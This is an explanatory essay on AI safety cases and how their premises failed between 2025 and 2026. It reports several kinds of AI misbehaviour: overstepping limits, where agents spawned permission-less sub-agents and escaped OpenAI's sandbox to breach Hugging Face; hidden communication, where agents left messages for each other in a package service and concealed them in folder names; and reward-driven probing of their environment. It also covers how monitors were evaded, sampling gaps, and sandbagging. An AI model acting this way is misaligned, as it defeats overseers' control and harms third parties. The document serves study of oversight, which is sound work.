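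Even so, an alarm at 32 is much more definite than developers' usual promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring, and calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

### The Composable Assurance Framework

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes automating more of this work. Its Composable Assurance Framework breaks the evidence in a safety case into small machine-readable records. Each record lists a property, the method used to measure it, the result, and the conditions under which the result holds. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the exact model or data set used in the test. When a developer changes one component, the software rechecks only the claims that depend on it, which makes checking every update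 practical.

The fingerprint helps with a common problem, in which test results come from a different version of a model than the one released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people had underestimated Mythos Preview partly because some published test results came from an early version much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. With Zhao's records, software could have flagged this mismatch.

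Zhao demonstrates the framework on a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. The developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, and the software calculates a new accuracy of 92% and attaches it to the combined collection. After deployment, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The software alerts an engineer because the rate is above the 3% limit. Because the rate is also above 4%, the software automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot.

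Zhao presents the case study as a proof of concept. It shows how records like these can trigger an alert, block a release or undo one, but the figures are illustrative, and it doesn't test whether the framework would catch failures that a competent team would miss. The automatic response may also be the wrong one. Zhao attributes the rise in errors to users who had begun asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. The indicator correctly detected that a premise about the users had failed, but the automatic response changed the software. The previous version would get the same questions, and nothing in the example suggests that it would answer them better.

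### How the inability claim ended

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for cyber risk. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

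In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross it soon. It also placed the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI based that decision on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all of them. It did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, up from 8. On CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can exploit known types of flaws in web applications, the score rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102. The company had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't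 consistent enough. If that judgment was based on CVE-Bench, the inability claim for GPT-5.2-Codex had very little margin.

OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out High capability for GPT-5.3-Codex. It did not conclude that the model had reached High, since it regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient. Irregular found that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks with several stages. The inability claim may therefore still have been true in February, but OpenAI could no longer support it. OpenAI learned this from its own tests before release, so it never sold GPT-5.3-Codex under an argument that had already failed. It relied instead on training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, acting against suspicious accounts, and checking the identity of people who often use its riskier abilities.

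Two months later the evidence was much stronger. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and Mythos Preview solved all of them in each of ten trials. It also found previously unknown flaws in real software and in many cases wrote working exploits for them. Anthropic limited the model to selected partners and monitored their use. AISI grades its challenges by skill levels much like the template's. The model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Someone directing such a model would have far more than an apprentice's skill available, at least on practice systems.

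A narrower inability claim was still possible. AISI's practice networks had no active defenders, and it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. OpenAI still assessed its models as High, not Critical. In August 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September after further tests, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring among the new restrictions. The claim that OpenAI's models were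 below Critical lasted about six months longer than the claim that they were below High.

### Premises that nobody measures

A dynamic safety case would have helped with some of this. If its indicators had included retests of older models with new tools, it could have shown that a model already on sale had become more dangerous. But it can only track premises that somebody has written down and found a way to measure.

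In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise is that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error caused 45 minutes of mistaken orders. Neither required stealth. Both happened before DeepMind wrote its safety case, so an indicator designed to detect changes would have missed both.

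The reviewers also checked whether the safety case had an expiry date. According to the model card, if a model stays below an early-warning threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests are below the danger level too. The reviewers objected that DeepMind is deliberately improving some of the tested abilities to make its products more useful. They wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would make it invalid.

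A premise can be hard to track even when it has a measurement, because the tests keep changing. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI introduced or revised its cyber tests in five system cards. It had good reason to, since old tests become too easy. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference in the ability to write exploits. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic added two cyber tests, including CyScenarioBench. But each new test needs a new threshold, and ideally new trials with human apprentices and experts to establish what the scores mean.

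Sometimes no suitable test is available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model's scores had roughly reached the point where the company could no longer easily rule out a higher risk level for automated AI research. Anthropic still ruled it out, based mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey. A company could repeat a survey every month, but it would be a weak basis for an automatic alarm.

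Defenders of the approach reasonably answer that an explicit argument is easier to challenge. The reviewers of the Gemini case could dispute the premise about human employees because DeepMind had published it. The work took six people about four person-months, so a developer can't repeat it for every update, but could do it once before automating the rest. Zhao concedes that the framework works best for quantifiable evidence, and proposes adding signed expert reviews that the software would require before approving a release.

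A cautious default also protects against the failure of some premises that nobody thought of. OpenAI had set warning thresholds for GPT-5.3-Codex below the level that would prove dangerous capability. In February 2026, once the model had passed them all, the company stopped relying on the inability argument. It didn't need to know which premise had failed, or whether any had. This approach works when dangerous models get high scores. If a model was sandbagging, or the testers had missed a tool that attackers were already using, the score would stay low and the developer would keep relying on the inability argument.

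## Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

A low score on a capability test is weak evidence of safety if the model may be hiding what it can do. A developer worried about this also has to make an argument about the model's goals and how it is monitored. Anthropic has published such an argument five times, in October 2025, twice in February 2026, and in April and August 2026. Each version reuses much of the previous one, so changes to the premises are fairly easy to see.

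### The pilot report

Anthropic (2025) wrote the first version as practice, before its safety policy required one. The pilot covers sabotage, which means actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions. The pilot leaves out people who misuse a model on purpose. It concentrates on Claude Opus 4 and concludes that the risk is "very low, but not completely negligible", based on three claims:

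1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

The first two claims allow Anthropic to rely on fairly simple monitoring, since a clumsy saboteur fails visibly and gives the company time to respond. Part of the evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent must finish an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a second model monitoring it. Opus 4 succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could reason in a hidden scratchpad. It never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the secret task despite instructions not to. This is good evidence for the second claim, but only where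 someone or something reads the model's reasoning.

Anthropic avoided calling its pilot risk report a safety case, except in a footnote. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the term might suggest the company had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when it was only describing the risk as it saw it. The report is still structured much like a safety case. Anthropic describes its findings about capabilities, its findings about goals and its safeguards as "all load-bearing".

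Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Code, the coding agent its staff use most, were modest. Claude Code can edit files and run commands, and for more than 90% of employees, a supervising model checked 10% of these actions, along with the steps that led up to them. A small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed privacy protections the supervising model couldn't yet provide. In an early trial on invented attacks, the supervising model caught half of them when Anthropic set it to raise false alarms on about 0.1% of ordinary traffic.

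### The scope of applicability

Small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour, so a conclusion about Opus 4 doesn't automatically carry over to its successors. The pilot therefore ends with a "scope of applicability", a table of 13 premises, each with an example of something that would undermine it. The conclusion extends to a later model for as long as none of these things has happened. These are some of the entries:

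- *Monitoring.* "Many forms of monitoring give visibility into the model's behavior." This premise fails if Anthropic deploys a new model somewhere it could do serious damage and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing.
- *Outside use.* No major government depends on Claude so much that the model could sway important decisions, and no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale.
- *Access.* "Our ordinary security measures make model weight exfiltration difficult", which means that a model would struggle to copy itself out of the company. A similar model that managed it would undermine the premise.
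- *Capability.* A new model can't reason much better than Opus 4. The limit is about three months of progress at the pace of early 2025.

Most of these entries are effectively triggers, and some include numbers. But Anthropic would first have to notice that a trigger had occurred, and the table doesn't list anyone responsible for checking.

Anthropic applied the scope table to Opus 4.1, a moderate upgrade, and found that the pilot report covered it. The report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less informative. Anthropic had largely stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and published the report on 28 October, when both models were already on sale. The scope table worked as intended, because it stopped anyone from applying the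 old conclusion to the new models. But it also meant that the only sabotage report Anthropic had published didn't cover two of the models it was selling.

### METR's review of the pilot

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed drafts of the pilot and saw the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), near the start of its review METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It followed up by asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how far training might have taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, and whether any employee had raised concerns about the report as a whistleblower.

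A checklist like this can reveal premises the developer never wrote down, because the reviewer decides what needs confirming. However, METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers can see which premises METR thought mattered but cannot tell whether they were true.

METR agreed that the risk was low, both for Opus 4 and for later models within scope. It mainly disagreed with the second claim. Planning a complicated sabotage may require the model to write out its reasoning, but a simple thought such as "this is probably a test" may not. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not detect. Anthropic might therefore have been overconfident in the pilot about the model's goals and about how much monitoring would catch. METR considered this unlikely for a model as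 limited as Opus 4, so the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. The scope table partly does this for future models. METR wanted it for the argument about Opus 4 too, where Anthropic had listed several reasons for each claim without ranking them.

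### Two reports in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed shortly after the model's launch. The pilot could not have covered this model. Anthropic had excluded Sonnet 4.5 partly because of its added capabilities, and by February it was calling Opus 4.6 its most capable model. So the company wrote a new argument instead of stretching the old one, with four claims:

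1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are fairly unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. It is too limited, both in long-term planning and in reasoning without writing anything down, to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards.

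The rating stayed at "very low but not negligible", but the argument no longer opened with the claim that the model was unreliable at complex work. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours.

The fourth claim drew largely on the employee survey that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher risk level for automated AI research. Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of the company's automated tests of that ability. In one test, it sped up low-level code 427-fold, above the 300-fold threshold for 40 hours of expert work. For the survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of them thought so.

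METR later criticised Anthropic for basing a capability finding on a survey of 16 staff. Even if the 16 were a random sample, the fact that none of them disagreed with the finding is compatible with up to 17% of all staff disagreeing ($0.83^{16} \approx 0.05$). A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but would still measure opinions. The respondents also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. Anthropic had promised to write sabotage reports for its strongest models so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on such subjective judgments, but it then used the survey as evidence in the sabotage report.

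Anthropic also revised the scope table. It added a premise about safeguards, with a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena as one clear reason for concern, and removed the premise that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic says it expects substantial use by major technology companies, including some frontier AI developers. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing frontier models. Anthropic thinks this probably prevents large, long-running use for that purpose, although privacy limits enforcement. The premise had a trigger attached in October but by February was one of several mitigating factors, which Anthropic rated as weak, though the argument may still be reasonable.

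Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later the same month, covers the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. It repeats the sabotage argument and adds three other risks: automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk from known weapons "very low" but "not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It expected to publish such a report every three to six months. Unlike a list of triggers, a schedule forces a review even when nobody has noticed a problem.

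### Mythos Preview and the end of the table

One premise in the February table was that progress would be gradual, with "no one model release representing a dramatic improvement in capabilities". This premise supported the first claim, because experience with earlier models is informative only if the new model resembles them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview was larger than the jump between previous releases, and that the company therefore gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. The numerical examples for this premise, such as a fivefold increase in one kind of training, are harder for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted part of the comparison.

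The risk rating became "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, but it was more capable, people used it with less supervision, and it sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for much stronger ones.

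The April update has no table of load-bearing premises. It says instead that Anthropic is "likely to redo our analysis" for training runs that could plausibly change its assessment. This makes it harder than before for a reader to know when to stop relying on the April conclusion. Anthropic now reviews everything on a schedule, but six months is a long time between reviews for a company that released Opus 4.6 in February and a much stronger model in April.

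Other premises are scattered through the text. Anthropic left out two of the eight routes to catastrophe, harm at other companies and harm in governments, because Mythos Preview "has not been deployed for general access". This premise is clear, and it would clearly need revisiting if the model were deployed for general access. The August report, which also covers newer models, includes both routes again.

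A less obvious premise is that employees will keep using the model for similar work. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model to test its methods, and its alignment assessment failed to detect the misalignment. The model behaved badly in situations that the company considered plausible but that did not occur in its staff's current work. Anthropic acknowledged that a real model with this flaw could start causing harm if internal use changed, "e.g. with the introduction of a new tool or scaffold". Its monitors did catch the trained model's bad behaviour, so the argument relied on them as a second line of defence, which would work only if they covered whatever the model did with the new tool.

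### What the monitors covered

By April the monitoring was much better than in the pilot. One monitor read the model's output. For most employees, it covered all output from the most common agent software when the model had reasoned before answering, and 5% of similar output from other tool-using agents. Another monitor, which also read the prompts, covered a quarter of the relevant exchanges from the common agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. At 0.2%, there is about a 10% chance that any exchange from an episode of 50 will be sampled. The monitors did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, or most evaluations.

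A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system. The monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategies from that work. Anthropic accepted that its defences relied "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", but argued that Mythos Preview didn't know about the gaps and was unlikely to guess them.

It also argued that a model that attempted sabotage once would probably do so again, which would give the monitors another chance. Suppose a model gets $n$ good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability $p$. The chance that it makes exactly one attempt is

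$$np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The probability of exactly one attempt is largest when $p = 1/n$, and for large $n$ it is then about 37%. Anthropic reasons that even at this rate, there is about a 63% chance that the model makes either no attempts or at least two.

This is correct, but it doesn't show that a model that tries once will probably try again. The 63% includes a 37% chance that the model does nothing at all. When the model does act, it makes only one attempt 58% of the time. If it took its opportunities three times as often, that figure would fall to 16%. The argument therefore works well for a model that attempts sabotage often, but poorly for one that rarely does. If there is only one damaging act, it matters a great deal whether anyone was monitoring that particular agent.

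Anthropic thought the gaps in coverage probably acted like a fixed reduction in the share of bad actions that the monitors catch. That is true if the unmonitored work is much like the rest. But if 10% of agent work is unmonitored and it contains half of the opportunities for serious harm, the monitors cover only 50% of those opportunities, rather than 90%. The pilot contained two signs that sensitive work might be over-represented in the unmonitored share. Some employees had opted out because they handled user data, and Anthropic expected experimental agents to have, in many cases, both more access and less monitoring than standard tools.

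### How access grew

Over the same period, Anthropic gave its models more to do. In the pilot, it expected most new uses of Opus 4 to be larger versions of things it had already tried with earlier models. In February, Opus 4.6 was working across research, training and security at Anthropic, sometimes with no human operator. Anthropic did not expect to give the model "higher security permissions than a single insider" without further safeguards. By April, Anthropic was occasionally granting Mythos Preview "relatively sensitive internal access". Mythos Preview could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions on Anthropic's list. The company wrote that "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances", meaning limits on what a model is in a position to do.

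Anthropic has remarked that access it would have refused a year earlier is now routine. The company loosened these limits through its own decisions, without any agent having to break out. Each extension of access may well have been sensible when someone approved it, since the models had become more reliable and useful. But limited access had been one reason for thinking the risk was very low. Once access expanded, the argument had to depend more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring. Anthropic said this in April, which is a point in favour of writing the reports. The February premise about permissions was also only an expectation. A premise monitor for it could have been simple, such as a weekly count of agents with access to each sensitive system, compared with the number in the last report.

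### From "very low" to "low"

The 186-page August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report's main argument. It also discusses an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that this model appears more powerful than the best Mythos model and that Anthropic does not plan to release it.

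The misalignment argument is more formal than before. Anthropic divides the risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations, and from unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular ones. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. The most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act without being detected. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

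In August, Anthropic also claimed that its threat modelling was sufficient, so that the eight listed routes to catastrophe were an adequate guide to the whole risk. This is close to a closed-world assumption. Anthropic was somewhat more careful in February and April. It doubted that anyone deeply understood the space of such risks, and it claimed only that the listed routes, together with others that share their risk factors and safeguards, account for the vast majority of the risk. Mowshowitz rejects the August claim on the grounds that Anthropic designed its defences with these eight routes in mind, so good results against them are little evidence that the defences would stop a ninth. The list also concentrates on intentional harm, and Mowshowitz thinks an AI could do comparable damage while pursuing an ordinary task.

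Taken at face value, the claims still led to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic raised it to "low" because it had become less certain of the argument. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, chiefly tests in which its models had reached the real internet without anyone at Anthropic noticing at the time. The incidents showed that the company could be wrong about what its models were able to reach, which reduces confidence in an argument that depends on monitoring and isolation. They didn't show that a model had dangerous goals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on the report, points out that all of the incidents occurred in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%, a figure the company had published in April.

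### The unmonitored agents

The August report also disclosed a case from inside the company, which the cybersecurity commentary covers under the heading "The Agent That Deleted the Jobs". According to the commentary, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logging nor its automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions still in place caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off.

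Anthropic had no monitoring records for this case. Such records would have let investigators read the agent's commands and reasoning to find out whether it knew it was exceeding its instructions, whether it tried anything else, and whether other agents had done the same before. Damage such as deleted jobs leaves traces even without monitoring, but an agent that read a sensitive file and did nothing with it might leave none. The absence of other known harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

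It is hard to identify a written premise that failed. Anthropic had claimed only that its monitors covered most employees and most agent use, and that remained true. The closest to a failed premise is a statement in the February sabotage report that staff occasionally ran small prototypes without further supervision "but usually with restricted tool permissions". The safety argument depended on a stronger premise, that no agent would have sensitive access while lacking both permission checks and monitoring. No version of the report states this, so someone who checked every stated premise each week could have missed the problem.

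The pilot's table came closest, treating the monitoring premise as doubtful if a new model worked in a dangerous setting and fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Anthropic probably meant this to apply to whole deployments, not one employee's session. But a sensitive cluster is a dangerous setting, and in this case one person or no one may have been watching. Anthropic had dropped the table by the time it disclosed the case.

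A useful premise monitor would compare how much work Anthropic's models do for each internal account with how much of that work reaches the monitoring system. Anthropic should already have both numbers. An account with heavy use and no monitored transcripts would stand out within a day. In October 2025, the pilot proposed something similar, a regular audit of internal computing that would show employees and their supervisors each account's model use. It also suggested monitoring that staff could add to experimental agents with trivial code changes. Anthropic thought this monitoring might reduce the risk by as much as half.

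Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the repairs. The company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The controls are probably more important for a case like this one, since they would make protection the default, and an old configuration file could no longer switch it off.

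### Revision in public or after the fact

On a favourable reading, Anthropic maintained its safety argument as a developer should. It published its premises, replaced those that no longer held for newer models, and raised its risk estimate when events gave it reason to. It also disclosed embarrassing failures that outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of discovering. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the main claims, was at first sceptical of the reports but now thinks they are valuable because Anthropic revealed much that it did not have to.

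The dates support a less favourable reading, that Anthropic documented weaknesses but did not fix them in time. The pilot described the summer of 2025 and appeared at the end of October. The August report had a shorter delay, appearing about a month after its 15 July cutoff, but the problems it describes were older. Anthropic had identified experimental agents as a weak point in October 2025, and ten months later it was reporting on agents that had run unmonitored on a sensitive cluster. It published the 0.2% sampling rate in April and widened its monitoring only after incidents had occurred in that traffic.

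Both readings fit the record, but they apply to different kinds of premise. The reports dealt fairly well with premises about the models themselves. A model launch is easy to notice, and Anthropic knew straight away that Sonnet 4.5 fell outside the pilot and that Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. The reports did worse with premises about how employees use the models. These can fail whenever somebody grants an agent access or reuses an old set of instructions, so a report that comes out every three to six months will usually be late. Those premises need continuous measurement, with the results published in the reports.

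Outside review has also lagged. METR examined the pilot report in detail, including the redacted passages. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to request an external review of the August report, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so.

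## OpenAI's test sandbox and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

To measure how well a model can hack, developers have to test it without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because a blocked model scores low whatever its ability. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such a test, called ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and on a more capable research model that it never intended to release. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw to retrieve a flag. While looking for ways to cheat, hundreds of agents got around the limits of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets.

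### The argument for testing with safeguards off

With the filters off, the case for running the test depended on the sandbox. If the sandbox was sealed, nothing an agent did inside it could hurt anyone outside. OpenAI did not present this as a safety case, but its accounts of the incident imply three load-bearing premises:

1. *Internet.* Agents have no route to the internet except the ones OpenAI controls.
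2. *Package service.* Agents use the shared package service only to install software.
3. *Separation.* Agents in separate runs do not affect one another.

Most programs need packages, which are ready-made software components that developers usually download from public sites. To keep its agents away from those sites, OpenAI hosted a commercial product called Artifactory, which fetched packages and stored copies. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the result "a highly isolated environment". The test sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they were connected to Artifactory, which had one and was shared by many agents.

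Keeping agents separate stops them from sharing a way out of the sandbox. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. A company that tests its sandbox with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of seeing an escape. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is about 86%, but on average only two do. If the agents can leave messages for one another, all 20,000 can learn the method from the first to find it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

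### From the first stray file to the breach

The premise about the package service failed first. On 20 April an agent stored an arbitrary file there, the earliest case OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident. On 12 May an agent in a training run couldn't get a file its task required, so it left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, so the separation between agents had failed too. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them do this, so they didn't need to break in.

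By 26 May agents had reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions. They got out, then and later, mainly by exploiting flaws in the package service, which had its own internet access. Around that date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed disallowed internet access. OpenAI staff had therefore seen evidence against all three premises more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

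On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and correctly worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they used that access until 4 July, when their traffic overloaded the service and took it down.

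Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July and took the service offline. Over two days they removed the shared login from new work, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and later that day they found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service.

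On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

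Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's research systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI therefore discovered its connection to the breach through an alert about a separate attack. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, since it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

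### Why the warnings changed so little

OpenAI's staff responded to each warning as a separate problem. On 5 July they had a compromised server, so they repaired it and asked whether it was safe to use again. The server could be safe without the sandbox being sealed. The repair closed particular routes through the package service, but the service still had internet access and agents in separate runs still shared it.

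According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and the 27 June responders had described it accurately. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is harsher in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, writing that the team that saw the board in May did nothing about it and calling the July repair a band-aid.

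If the three premises had been written down, anyone who checked the late-May observations against them would have found that the observations contradicted all three. The claim that the tests could not hurt outsiders would then have had no support, and OpenAI would have needed a new argument before running another cyber test with the filters off. As far as OpenAI's accounts show, nobody reconsidered the argument until 19 July, when responders began stopping the tests.

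Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. Agents first built the message board during training, and the people who saw it may have had no reason to think about cyber tests. But training runs and cyber tests used the same package service, so a failure in one was evidence about the other. If agents should only have been fetching packages, a simple premise monitor could have raised an alarm the first time they stored any other file. That alarm would have gone off on 20 April, 82 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. This assumes that software can distinguish such files from stored packages, which seems feasible for plain notes but would have been harder later, when agents hid messages in folder names.

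Ignoring the early failures probably also made the later ones more likely. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on. Some solved tasks this way and were rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. The premises about the sandbox had therefore already failed during training when OpenAI tested the resulting model in an environment that depended on them.

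The argument also depended on agents giving up when they could not solve a task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the people who created the test had warned that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. That makes an unsolved task roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

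$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

### What OpenAI changed

By 20 July OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from running and begun cutting off its research sandboxes from outside networks. It later removed the package service from that environment, and on 25 July it stopped all work with the research model. High-risk code must now run inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer) with two independent layers of network controls around it. This setup is meant to prevent a single failed control from opening a route out.

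OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had used these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these cyber tests. It now requires them for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, although after learning what had happened, OpenAI made the monitors it used in its investigation better at catching this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

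OpenAI now also requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as safety cases do. If the rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the responders would have had to pause the run, because they already knew the alert was real.

OpenAI concludes that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once", because computing environments change quickly and several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. An invariant is a property that a system should always have, so it would be a premise in a safety case. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its sandboxes continuously to check that the invariants still hold. In this incident, though, much of the change was in the agents. They found flaws in the package service that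 neither its maker nor OpenAI had known about, so the same sandbox could have been adequate for weaker models but not for these. Continuous attacks by current models would test for gaps caused by either kind of change, provided that the attacking models are as capable and persistent as the ones inside the sandbox.

Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of these repairs. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, and almost all of their data dates from 7 July or later. The public therefore knows about the May and June warnings mostly from OpenAI. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, objects that an independent reviewer should have examined exactly what the agreement excluded.

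### Whether a stronger sandbox would be enough

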